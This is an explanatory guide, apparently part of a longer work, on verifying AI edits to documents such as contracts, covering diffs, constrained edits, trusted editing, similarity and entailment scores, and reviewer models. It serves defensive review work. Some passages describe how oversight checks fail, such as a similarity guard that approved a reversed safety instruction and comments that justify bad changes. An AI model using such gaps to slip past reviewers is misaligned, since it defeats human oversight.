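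Tracked changes record only the edits made with tracking on. DavisRoe, in a guide for lawyers on the website Attorney at Work, recommends Word's Compare feature for catching untracked edits by outside reviewers, and the same advice applies to an AI. If either file has tracked changes, Word offers to accept them before it compares the two, so the result shows both the AI's tracked and untracked edits. Word will also treat a colleague's unapproved suggestions in the original as accepted text, so someone should accept or reject those before saving the original.

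The AI's list of its changes is still useful, because reviewers can start with any change that appears in the diff but not in the list. Martin and Van Durme's system keeps one record of the claims it proposes to add and another of the changes to the text. It produces the second by comparing the new document with the old one. The two records together should be easier to review than a diff alone, though the experiments had no human reviewers to confirm this.

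### Three ways to let an AI edit

In the simplest arrangement, the AI returns a whole new document. This takes no special software and gives the AI the most freedom to improve the prose. But the AI has to generate every word again, so any word can change.

Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, measured how reliably models rewrite configuration files, which hold the settings for running software. Each of 83 tasks changed one known value, and each model attempted every task five times. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the smaller model, rewrote the file correctly 2.4% of the time, and its diffs averaged 921 lines. Claude Sonnet 5 was correct 97.6% of the time, but on six tasks it succeeded in some attempts and damaged the file in others. Nearly all the tasks came from a single file, so the rates could be quite different for other files.

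A diff isn't much help after a rewrite like Flash's, because nearly every line has changed and reviewers tire long before they have judged thousands of tracked changes. For a light copy-edit, it's reasonable to reject any version with a diff far larger than the job should need, and ask for separate edits.

In the second arrangement, the AI returns separate edits and a program applies them. *FilingLoop* (2026) uses this method for corporate filings. Each edit gives a passage to find and its replacement, so nothing outside the quoted passages can change. The passage must be at least five words long and occur exactly once in the document. The program returns any edit it can't apply, with the reason.

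Contracts repeat themselves, so a quoted passage may well occur twice. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 of 97 find-and-replace edits failed for this reason, even though the edits themselves were correct. The remedy is to quote a longer passage, and the program should never guess. Davineni shows what guessing can do. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its edits as diffs, a tolerant program managed to apply 96% of them, but at least 14% of those went in wrongly, with no error message. A stricter program, which required the surrounding text to match in exactly one place, put in 67.5% of the edits correctly and none wrongly. Rejected edits cost time, but somebody knows about them. (General-purpose file tools offer no such protection, and in the tests by Laban and colleagues they made the damage slightly worse.)

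The program can also check an edit's content before applying it. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for scientific manuscripts that accepts an edit of up to 40 lines only if the document still compiles and every number and citation appears in an approved record. Otherwise it restores the last good version. Yang planted eight kinds of fault, one at a time, in 24 short, artificial articles, creating 192 repair jobs. The system accepted an edit from a Qwen model in 75% of them. All the other attempts failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. Adding one instruction raised acceptance to 100%. Yang is affiliated with the company that uses PatchWrite, but reports its weak points in detail. One accepted edit replaced a fake citation with a real one that belonged to a different sentence. And when PatchWrite rejects an edit,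 it rewrites the whole section, which brings back the risk of unintended changes. For a contract, a rejected edit should go to a person instead.

Making separate edits instead of rewriting the text may lower quality a little. *Reviser* (2026) compared very small models that made local edits with similar ones that rewrote the text. The rewriters changed more text that they should have kept, but were better at correcting grammar on some tests. In *MemMend* (2026), which repaired answers to questions, local edits scored 0.8 points higher than rewriting on a measure of word overlap, with no clear difference in judged quality. Neither study tested a current model on long documents, so the loss for a contract is uncertain. The larger remaining risk is that the AI proposes an edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing "must" with "should", and the program applies it exactly.

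In the third arrangement, *trusted editing*, the AI only comments, and a person or a trusted weaker model makes the change. If the AI comments that the sentence about defects is hard to follow, for example, the contract manager decides whether that's true and, if so, rewrites it. Researchers in AI control study similar arrangements.

Trusted editing takes the most human time, and the quality of the final wording is limited by the skill of the person or weaker model that writes it. Some risk also remains, because a comment can give a plausible reason for a bad change. If the AI supplies a replacement sentence and the manager pastes it in, the AI has in effect edited the contract. Comments on important clauses should therefore describe the problem and leave the wording to someone else. A trusted weaker model shouldn't retype the document, given how badly Davineni's smaller model did at that.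 Like any other model, it can return separate edits for a program to apply.

For most contracts, separate edits are a sensible default, with trusted editing for the clauses on duties, money and deadlines. A whole new document is fine for a speech or blog post that its author will read closely anyway.

### A rule for a copy-edit

A program can't apply a permission such as "fix the language but keep the meaning", because it can't tell whether an edit has kept the meaning. The rule below therefore uses features that a program can recognise in a diff. "Stop" means that the original wording stays unless somebody with authority over the document approves the change.

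| Change in the diff | Action |
|---|---|
| Spelling, where the old word isn't in the dictionary and the new one is its closest match | Accept |
| Extra spaces; a missing full stop at the end of a sentence | Accept |
| Numbers, dates, units and sums of money | Stop |
| Names and defined terms, such as "the Contractor" | Stop |
| Negations and exceptions: not, no, never, without, unless, except | Stop |
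| Words of obligation and permission: must, shall, should, may, can, will, need | Stop |
| Anything else, including commas | Review |

If a change fits more than one row, the strictest action applies, so correcting "shoud" to "should" also needs approval. The rule stops both changes in the contract clause. The first involves "must" and "should", which are both on the list. The second removes "may", which is on the list, and changes "affect" to "affects", which looks like a routine grammar correction. The program should stop the whole block. Otherwise it would restore "may", keep "affects" and produce "any defect that may affects safety".

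The program also has to check that each protected word is still in its original place. If it only checked that every number in the edited version occurs somewhere in the original, it would pass a contract in which the AI had changed a 10-day notice period to 30 days and a 30-day payment period to 10.

Comma changes go to review because they can change what a duty covers. "The contractor must replace the valves, which are faulty" requires replacing all the valves. Without the comma, the sentence may require replacing only the faulty ones. The review row also covers changes from "suggests" to "proves" and from "after delivery" to "after acceptance", neither of which involves a word on the stop lists. No list of dangerous words would be complete, so it's safer to list the few harmless changes and have someone review the rest.

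The rule will needlessly stop some edits, such as a change from "10" to "ten". This is a minor inconvenience in a contract, but it would be very frustrating in a novel, where characters can use "can" and "may" interchangeably.

The rule and a diff both sort changes without assessing how much they matter. Clio warns lawyers that Word's Compare feature treats a swap of "may" for "shall" much like a change of font. Clio sells software and so has a commercial interest in this warning, but its description of Compare is fair.

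### A correct edit that makes another sentence wrong

Everything so far concerns words that the AI changed. Sometimes the trouble is in words it left alone.

Suppose the client asks the AI to extend the notice period in the contract from 10 days to 30, and it changes only that. Another clause says the client will inspect each defect within three weeks of its discovery, after receiving the contractor's notice. The inspection may now be due before the notice is. The diff shows only the authorised change, with no change to the inspection clause.

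*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) uses the term *cascade propagation* for carrying a change through to everything that depends on it. The benchmark uses artificial research papers in which one fact changes. In one paper, a collection drops from 215 documents to 80. An editor then has to correct sentences that repeat the number and sentences that describe the collection as "medium-scale" or as "spanning a few hundred items".

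The AI editors were almost perfect when a sentence stated the number itself. On 461 harder cases, where the wording depended on the fact only indirectly, the five systems corrected between 15% and 70%. The best one, a Claude Opus model, fell from 70% to 56% when it had to write a plan first. Another Claude model graded most of the hard cases, though its grades closely matched an outside person's on a small sample. The tests date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may miss fewer cases.

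Dependent wording of this kind is common in real papers. Kruthof used a language model to search 199 recent papers about datasets and benchmarks, and found that 37% contained a description that depended on a number, such as "large-scale". Cross-references can also go out of date, and *LEDGER* (2026) includes 200 test edits that affect other passages in this way.

Narrow permissions make this problem worse, because an AI that is allowed to change only the notice clause can't repair the inspection clause, even if it notices the conflict. The best compromise is to keep the permission narrow and ask the AI to list in comments any other passages the change may affect. Somebody should also search for the old figure and read the clauses that depend on it, since even the best editor in the test missed about three in ten of the harder cases.

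### When the original is gone

A diff requires the original, so if it is missing, the first step is to look for another copy. The other party may have one, or there may be one in an email attachment, a backup or the document's version history. Even an earlier draft allows a partial comparison.

If no copy turns up, software may still be able to show where an AI has edited the text. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on pairs of human texts and AI-edited versions. During training, a program matched the words in each pair and labelled every word in the edited version as kept, substituted or inserted. The model learned to predict from the edited text alone which words the AI had changed, and how much. Given a random edited word and a random untouched word, it ranks the edited one higher about 88.5% of the time.

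The score also responds specifically to AI editing. In 86 sets of essays, the average score stayed at about 0.01 after human revision, but was 0.59 for AI-edited versions of the same essays.

MixDetect measures how much an AI has edited, not whether the edits changed the meaning. A substituted word's score reflects how much it differs from the original word in context, so a harmless paraphrase can score higher than a small change to an obligation. Light corrections barely changed the scores. Deleted words leave nothing to label, so the method can't show where a "not", a "perhaps" or an "except when wet" was removed. It also ignores punctuation. If the AI had permission to polish the whole document, edited words will appear throughout it.

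MixDetect also can't recover the old wording. If it marked "should" in the contract clause, the client would have a reason to ask whoever drafted the clause what it used to say, but no evidence that it said "must". Bao and colleagues warn that the scores may vary with writing style, language and editing model, and shouldn't be the only basis for high-stakes decisions about authorship or misconduct.

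## Testing whether a change preserved the meaning

A diff of a heavily edited report can list hundreds of changes, and few reviewers have time to read them all with equal care. Several kinds of program try to identify the changes that probably altered the meaning, by comparing the passage before and after each edit and giving the pair a score. The most common ones measure how similar the two versions are, which is a poor guide to whether an edit of one or two words changed the meaning.

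### Similarity scores

The simplest *similarity score* counts shared words. Token Jaccard, for example, is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions divided by the number that appear in either. The original and edited versions of the contract clause share 12 of 17 words, for a score of 0.71. A faithful rewrite can score much lower. "If a fault might affect safety, the contractor has to tell the client about it within ten days" keeps the duty and its scope, but it shares only 7 of 25 words with the original, for a score of 0.28.

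BLEU, a standard measure for grading machine translation, also counts shared sequences of words and has the same weakness. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a reference sentence, "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

Sentence vectors, the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces, handle synonyms better. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two of these vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. "Notify" and "inform" get similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, but "must" and "should" get similar vectors for the same reason. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this learning from context as the reason text vectors are insensitive to negation and opposites.

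Cosine similarity can give absurd results. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98.

Larger tests had similar results. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers to factual questions and changed only the key fact in each, as when "Paris" becomes "Madrid". The average cosine similarity between the right and wrong answers was 0.91. Embedding models have particular trouble with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 of them questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. The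 models' vectors placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

BERTScore, the measure that Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares words instead of whole sentences. It works in three steps:

1. A language model gives every word a vector that depends on the words around it.
2. For each word in one version, the program finds the most similar word in the other version.
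3. The program averages these best matches over the original and over the edited version, then combines the two averages.

One changed word barely moves the score because BERTScore averages over all the words. Suppose an edit to the contract clause changes only "must" to "should", which have a similarity of 0.8, and the other 15 words match perfectly. The average is (15 + 0.8) / 16, or about 0.99. Even if the similarity of "must" and "should" were 0, the average would be 0.94. In a 200-word passage, the original edit would give 0.999. A real score would be slightly lower, because changing one word also shifts its neighbours' vectors. BERTScore has an option to give rare words more weight, but "must" and "not" are common words, so this would probably make the score even less sensitive to changes in them.

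Sentence vectors are also less reliable for longer passages. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) gave embedding models a text in one of many languages and two English versions, one with an altered meaning, then checked whether the models' vectors placed the correct version closer to the original text. Accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. The test involved translation, so the size of the drop may differ for edits within English. Still, it makes sense to compare each changed sentence with its old version instead of whole pages.

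### A guard that approved every edit

Some software already uses similarity scores to decide whether a text still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a guard in a working AI system that is meant to flag rewritten instructions that have drifted from the original. The guard's threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.60.

Frias tested the guard on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and the guard passed all 71. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.83. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.96.

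A stricter threshold wouldn't have fixed the guard. In the first of the two sets of examples, every edit that weakened "must" to "should" scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did, so any threshold strict enough to stop those edits would have stopped all the faithful rewrites too. As with the contract clause, this is because reversing an instruction can take one word, while restating it faithfully may replace most of its words.

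The vectors contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that changed a similar number of words, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase closer to the original 79% to 90% of the time. This is encouraging for light copy-edits, where most harmless changes are also small. But the best threshold moved by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on how many words had changed, so a threshold that suits a light edit could fail badly on a heavy one. The study is small, with ten pairs in each category labelled by one person, and it covered only one complete system.

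### The two-way entailment test

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models, take two texts and estimate the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The *two-way entailment test* runs the model in both directions and uses the lower of the two entailment probabilities as the score.

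For the contract clause, entailment needs to be checked in both directions. If the contractor must notify the client of any defect that may affect safety, it plausibly follows that the contractor should notify the client of any defect that does affect safety. The original therefore entails the edited version, or comes close to entailing it. The edited version doesn't entail the original, because a recommendation doesn't create a duty and a rule about defects that affect safety doesn't cover those that only might.

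Suppose a model estimates a 0.9 probability that the original entails the edited version, but only a 0.1 probability that the edited version entails the original. A one-way test from the original scores the edit 0.9 and passes it, while the two-way test uses the lower probability, 0.1, and flags it.

Running only the reverse direction would catch this edit but miss others. The table covers some edits to the same imaginary contract, and its entries come from ordinary reasoning, not a model's output.

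| Edit | Original entails edited version? | Edited version entails original? |
|---|---|---|
| "must notify" → "should notify" | Plausibly | No |
| "may inspect" → "must inspect" | No | Yes |
| "late or unsafe" → "late and unsafe" | Yes | No |
| "all pipes" → "all water pipes" | Yes | No |
| "after delivery" → "after acceptance" | No | No |
| "notify" → "inform" | Yes | Yes |

The reviewer can also tell what to look for from which direction fails. If the original doesn't entail the edited version, the edit has added something, such as the client's new duty to inspect, and if the edited version doesn't entail the original, the edit has left something out.

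Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, compared entailment models with similarity scores. They took a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a copy with an error, such as $100 billion in trade changed to $814 billion. A good measure should score the paraphrase higher. For content errors, the entailment models did so about 92% of the time, compared with 61% for BERTScore and 27% to 29% for two word-overlap measures. The word-overlap measures did worse than chance because the faulty copy usually shared more words with the original than the paraphrase did.

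Entailment models have the opposite weakness of flagging harmless differences. Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers, such as "It is Paris", with wordier versions of the same answer, and an entailment model gave the pairs an average score of only 0.29. The low score is partly reasonable, because "It is Paris" leaves "it" undefined. Contract sentences also depend on context, such as a definition three pages earlier. Adding the relevant definition or the previous sentence to both versions should prevent some false alarms.

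Performance may also fall on unfamiliar text. Frias tried replacing the similarity guard with an entailment model. On the first set of examples, the model ranked a faithful rewrite above a harmful one 83% of the time. On a second set, written separately, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The second set had only 40 examples, so the true figure could be from about 36% to 71%.

The entailment models in these tests are small by current standards. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026), an entailment model recognised paraphrases correctly in 85% of 400 hand-labelled cases, while GPT-4 with a suitable prompt did so in 98%. The sentences were fairly short, and the study did not test subtle edits to contracts.

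### LexFlip: 373 edits to Quebec law

*LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) is the most direct test of these measures on legal wording. Baral took French sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and highway safety, and made one small change to each, for 373 edits in all. Some edits replaced *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). Others dropped a negation, multiplied an amount by ten, or swapped the insurer and the insured. The average token Jaccard similarity between the original and edited sentences was 0.93.

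Raw scores are hard to compare, because some measures give two unrelated sentences a score near 0 and others give them 0.3 or more. Baral therefore calculates a *margin*, which shows how much of a measure's working range the edit uses up:

> margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

Here "identical" is the average score of a sentence paired with itself, "edited" is the average with its altered version, and "unrelated" is the average with a different sentence from the same statutes. A margin of 0 means altered sentences score as high on average as identical ones, and a margin of 1 means they score as low as unrelated ones. For the two-way entailment test, the margin is (0.784 − 0.265) / (0.784 − 0.010), or 0.67.

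| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Entailment, edited version to original only | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| Entailment, original to edited version only | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Seven vector and BERTScore measures | 1.000 | 0.972–0.983 | 0.193–0.393 | 0.022–0.039 |

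Scores from the seven vector and BERTScore measures covered less of their range on these edits than a plain count of shared words did. The two-way test did clearly better than either one-way test, as expected when some edits weaken a rule and others strengthen it.

Some edits were much harder to detect than others. Dropping a negation produced an average margin of 0.333 across the study's 13 measures, while swapping "and" with "or" produced 0.069. Swapping the insurer with the insured produced only 0.035, even though it can reverse who owes what to whom. The averages are all low because most of the measures are similarity scores, but their order still helps show where a reviewer should take extra care.

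The judge was a general-purpose DeepSeek model. Its prompt included a marking scheme written for human raters, which took one point off a score of ten for each legal error. Even a complete reversal of meaning can count as a single error under that scheme, and the altered sentences scored 6.69 on average. Baral measured a margin of 0.421 for the judge with the marking scheme and 0.687 with a bare instruction that left out the list of error types. Repeating the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002, so much of the judge's poor result came from the prompt's wording. With the better wording, the judge was about as sensitive as the two-way test.

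The judge also scored opposite changes differently, with an average of 4.72 when "must" became "may" but 8.02 when "may" became "must". The second change can create a legal duty, so 8.02 is probably too high.

#### What the margins leave open

LexFlip has no harmless edits for comparison, so its margin of 0.670 is hard to interpret. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing any targeted change with paraphrases that alter a similar share of the words. For the contract clause, that means comparing the change from "must" to "should" with a change from "notify" to "inform". If both cut the entailment score to 0.27, the test is detecting edits in general and doesn't help find changes of meaning. Baral acknowledges the lack of harmless edits and says the next version should include them. The false-alarm rate could be high, given the near-chance result Frias got on new text.

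The edits also come from templates, with one change per sentence. Negations, quantities and words of obligation resemble the training data of entailment models, so the two-way test may have had an advantage that it would lose on less standard edits. No lawyers rated the results, and Baral asserts without testing that each edit changes the law. That assumption is safe enough for "must" and "may", but less so for "and" and "or", which Baral treats as a separate group.

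The entailment model also gave sentences paired with themselves an average score of only 0.784, although every sentence entails itself and should score 1. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag many unchanged sentences. The diff solves part of this problem, because unchanged sentences don't need to be tested. For changed sentences, it seems better to compare each score with the original sentence's score against itself than to use one threshold for the whole document.

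### Five law students, 297 clauses

All these measures assume that there is a right answer to whether two texts mean the same thing. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) show how hard it can be to get one. They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms, and paid five law students to rate from 1 to 10 how well each simplified version preserved the legal meaning. The students first decided whether the version was accurate, imprecise or plainly wrong, then took off points for errors such as omissions and invented facts. Before they started, the students practised on 15 examples and got feedback.

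Pairs of students gave the same score only 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.10. That figure somewhat understates the agreement, because it counts scores of 9 and 10 as no closer than scores of 1 and 10. Baral recalculated alpha to account for the distance between scores and got 0.325, which is still low.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. Three of the students gave an average rating of 7.61, and the other two gave an average of 4.34. On 63% of the passages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that some students may have used their legal knowledge to fill in context, since none of them saw the rest of the contract.

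Most of the students were also reluctant to call any two texts equivalent, so the researchers worded the top of the scale as "tends to be preserved". The reluctance is understandable, because words that are much the same in everyday speech can differ in law. Under Quebec law, for example, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping those two words matters if someone makes a claim about a bicycle.

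Anyone who claims that two texts "mean the same" therefore needs to say for whom and for what purpose. Narrower questions are easier to answer, such as whether the contractor still has a duty to give notice and whether that duty still covers suspected defects. People would probably agree more about a single changed word than about a simplification that rewrites the whole sentence, although this study didn't test that.

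The ratings are also a poor standard for choosing a measure. Baral found that the difference in length between the two versions correlated at 0.64 with the students' average rating. The best similarity or entailment measure reached 0.48, and a typical student's correlation with the average of the other four was 0.60. Length probably did well because the most common error was leaving something out, which shortens the text. But on the LexFlip edits, length had a margin of 0.011, the lowest of anything Baral tested. Before relying on a product whose "meaning score" agrees with human ratings, a buyer should ask how it scores a change from "must" to "may".

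### Comparing fields instead of sentences

For some documents, a program can convert both versions into structured data and compare the data instead of the sentences. DELEGATE-52, the test of long editing jobs, does this, so its recipe score penalises a wrong amount of butter but not a change of units. The score also ignores the order of the ingredients, whereas a diff would mark reordered ingredients as a change.

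The contract clause can be broken up in a similar way.

| Field | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Contractor | Contractor |
| Force | Must | Should |
| Action | Notify the client | Notify the client |
| Deadline | 10 days | 10 days |
| Trigger | Defect that may affect safety | Defect that affects safety |

A reviewer can see at once that the force and the trigger have changed. Listing the fields that differ is better than combining them into a score, because an average over a long contract would hide the changes again.

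Laban and colleagues tested several general-purpose measures, not only embeddings, as substitutes for field comparisons on 9,851 edited documents. The hard cases were the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's, because missing text doesn't reveal the problem there. On these, the best general measure was GPT 5.4 prompted to rate whether the documents were equivalent. Its rank correlation with the field scores was 0.474, so it explained about 22% of the variance in them. BERTScore's correlation was only 0.284, probably because it processed only the first 512 tokens of each document, and most documents were several times longer.

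The measures based on shared characters or words lowered documents' scores for harmless formatting changes, while embeddings and prompted judges gave high scores to documents with serious errors. The second failure is worse for someone looking for sabotage or damaging mistakes.

This comparison treats the field scores as correct, but they can miss damage. Laban and colleagues tested each program by removing parts of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion. They concede that a program can't detect damage to anything it doesn't extract. If the contract table had no field for the trigger, the program would miss the change from "may affect" to "affects".

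Someone also has to write the extraction program, which is easy for a ledger and very hard for a contract. A language model could fill in the fields instead, but models sometimes confuse permission with obligation when they turn legal text into rules. If a model records the force as "must" for both versions, the comparison won't show the change. One precaution is to have a person check the original's fields once, then reuse that list for every later edit.

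### Which test suits which document

| Document | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Ledger, price list, recipe or settings file | Extract the fields and compare them exactly |
| Contract, policy or safety instruction | Compare fields for duties, deadlines and sums, then run two-way entailment on each changed sentence |
| Report or essay after a light edit | Two-way entailment on each changed sentence |
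| Report or essay after a heavy rewrite | Use sentence vectors to match old sentences with new ones, then two-way entailment on each match |
| Fiction or poetry | A human reader |

Sentence vectors are useful after a heavy rewrite because they are good at finding sentences on the same subject. An old sentence with no close match may have been deleted, and a person should look for it. The vectors shouldn't be used to decide whether a matched pair means the same thing.

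None of these tests can prove that an edit is safe. In LexFlip, the two-way test scored the altered sentence no lower than the unchanged one in 6.7% of cases, about 25 of the 373 edits. In those cases, any threshold that flagged the edit would also have flagged the unchanged sentence. Baral concludes that a measure that can't distinguish "must" from "may" should never be used to decide whether a simplified clause is fit to publish, and recommends using automatic scores to rank clauses for human review.

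Ranking can still save a lot of work. Suppose an AI has made 1,000 edits, 20 of which alter the meaning, and a reviewer has time to read 200. A random 200 would contain about four of the 20. If a test gives low scores to most edits that alter the meaning, the 200 lowest-scoring edits might contain 16 of them. The other four would be among the 800 unread edits, so it's worth reading every edit to a clause about money, duties or safety, whatever its score.

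## Using language models as reviewers, including weaker ones

A *reviewer model* is a language model that inspects another model's edits. It can describe what is wrong with an edit, whereas a score can only rank edits by how suspicious they are. If the description is that the contractor no longer has to give notice of defects, a person can check that against the two versions of the clause in a few seconds.

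How well a reviewer model detects changes of meaning depends heavily on whether it has the original. People call the job "review" either way, but a model's results with both versions are a poor guide to its results with the final text alone.

### Scoring two versions

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate from 0 to 100 how similar in meaning two versions of a passage were when they differed in one sentence. They took the passages from Wikipedia and altered a sentence by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. The altered sentence had zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it, which gives 100 combinations. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from an unrelated one. Seven models, three kinds of alteration, two sources of surrounding text and 100 combinations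 make 4,200 settings, each with at least 100 documents.

Every model's average score rose with the length of the passage, because the score describes the whole passage and one altered sentence is a smaller part of a longer passage. If every sentence counted equally and the altered one lost all its meaning, a passage of k sentences would score 100 × (k − 1)/k, which is 0 for one sentence, 90 for ten and about 95 for nineteen. The real scores don't follow this formula exactly. A single sentence and its negation averaged between 18 and 52, depending on the model, rather than 0, presumably because they share a subject.

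The models also use the scale differently. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one sentence negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A company that sent every passage scoring below 90 to a person would therefore catch most of these edits with GPT-4o and almost none with the newer Sol. A threshold chosen for one model may not work for another, though catching more edits at this threshold doesn't make GPT-4o the better reviewer.

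GPT-4o and Gemma 4 deducted up to five or six more points when the altered sentence was in the first half of the passage. For the other five models, the difference was about one point at most. The effect also depends on the prompt. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the scoring bands, Gemma's extra penalty for early negations fell from 6.0 points to 0.9.

All seven models penalised negation most and a swap of "and" with "or" least. In a version of the test where the top band was for "completely equivalent" documents, Gemma put 75% of the and/or swaps in that band.

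The models were given both texts and asked how much the change mattered, so these results don't measure how often they missed a change. Gemma scored identical passages at exactly 100 more than 99% of the time, but its most common score for and/or swaps in the top band was 98. It probably detected the swap but treated it as minor. For a contract, someone other than the model should decide whether a change matters, so asking the model for the differences is more useful than asking it for a score.

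Aksoy and colleagues also tried to make the scoring more objective by having Gemma break each passage into short statements of fact and a program compare the two lists. The scores were unreliable because Gemma extracted different facts on different passes. Identical passages scored 58 on average, and an altered pair scored higher than an identical pair of the same length about 40% of the time. Anyone who uses a model to fill in the fields of a contract should first run it twice on the same text.

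### The same edit in a reworded passage

In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) asked four models to judge whether an edited passage preserved the meaning of the original, instead of asking for a score. The test used 80 passages, each with one planted edit that changed how strong, frequent or precise a claim was. For example, one edit changed a mineral sample's water content from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". In the first condition, the planted edit was the only change. In the second, a model had also reworded everything around the edited sentence. The third used the same reworded passages but added a short checklist to the prompt. The correct answer was always no, and the table shows how often each model answered yes.

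| Reviewer model | Edit alone | Reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Rewording made every model more lenient towards exactly the same sentence, even though the rewording introduced errors of its own. In a sample of 24 reworded passages, 20 had a possible change of meaning besides the planted one, so the models answered no less often despite having more reasons to do so. This is another argument for keeping an AI editor's changes small.

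The checklist required the models to check factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and cause. It also made a change in certainty sufficient reason to reject a passage, and this rule may explain much of the checklist's effect. Without the checklist, DeepSeek noticed the planted edit in one reworded passage but approved the passage anyway, describing the edit as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of that change.

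It's unclear how many false alarms the checklist causes, because Kaliutau didn't include any faithful paraphrases. The only harmless versions were copies of the original with a heading added. The models accepted nearly all of these overall, but GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77. A reviewer that rejects a copy because of an added heading will probably reject a fair number of good paraphrases too.

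### Finding the exact words

A yes or no for a whole passage doesn't show the reader where the problem is. *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can locate it. The paper's benchmark, LegDiff, has 154 pairs of paragraphs from nine Russian legal codes, before and after real amendments. Two annotators marked the phrases that contradicted each other and those that added something. They agreed 71% of the time, and a moderator settled the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 then paraphrased the parts that had kept their meaning, so that a model couldn't find the amendments just by looking for different words.

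A model has to mark the matching phrases in both paragraphs and label each pair as equivalent, contradictory or an addition. The F1 score combines the share of the annotators' phrases that the model found with the share of its answers that were right, and 100 is perfect. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 72.5 for additions and 52.7 for equivalent phrases, but only 29.8 for contradictions.

The scoring is harsh on short phrases. A model's phrase counts as a match only if it and the annotators' phrase share at least 80% of their words. If the annotators had marked "must" in the contract clause and a model marked "must notify", the overlap would be one word out of two, so a useful answer would count as wrong. When Rykov and colleagues lowered the requirement to 25%, GPT-5.2's score for contradictions rose to 51.1, which is much better but still far from reliable.

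They also ran the test without the paraphrasing, which is closer to a light copy-edit. In that version, an ordinary diff program found contradictions almost as well as the best models.

| Method | Contradictions, rest paraphrased | Contradictions, rest unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Diff program | 7.6 | 40.2 |

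The diff program treated every replaced phrase as a contradiction, regardless of meaning. So for a light edit, it makes sense to use a diff to find the changes and a model to explain what each one does. After a heavy rewrite, a diff is nearly useless for finding changes of meaning, and a strong model is the better choice, though the model will miss a lot.

#### Whole documents in two languages

Comparing documents is hardest when they are long and in different languages. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) collects 224 Swiss government web pages that exist in English, German, French and Italian. The versions differ because of translation errors or because someone updated only one of them. Annotators gave each word that differed in meaning a score from 1 (a minor detail) to 5 (completely different), and all other words counted as 0.

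The best system's scores had a rank correlation with the annotators' scores of 0.21 for English and German, 0.12 for English and French, and 0.26 for English and Italian. The correlation between two annotators who marked the same pages was between 0.44 and 0.65, so the task is hard for people too. GPT-4o, prompted with three examples, had correlations of at most 0.06. Its correlations had been above 0.40 on an earlier benchmark, which joined up to five sentences into artificial documents.

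The real pages are harder for several reasons. They average around 400 words, and some run to more than 2,500. Word order and sentence boundaries change between languages, so the texts are hard to line up and a diff doesn't help. Real differences are also rarer than in the artificial documents. Models have to return one score for every word, and they miscount. They also marked too few differences, especially near the end of a document or in the second text.

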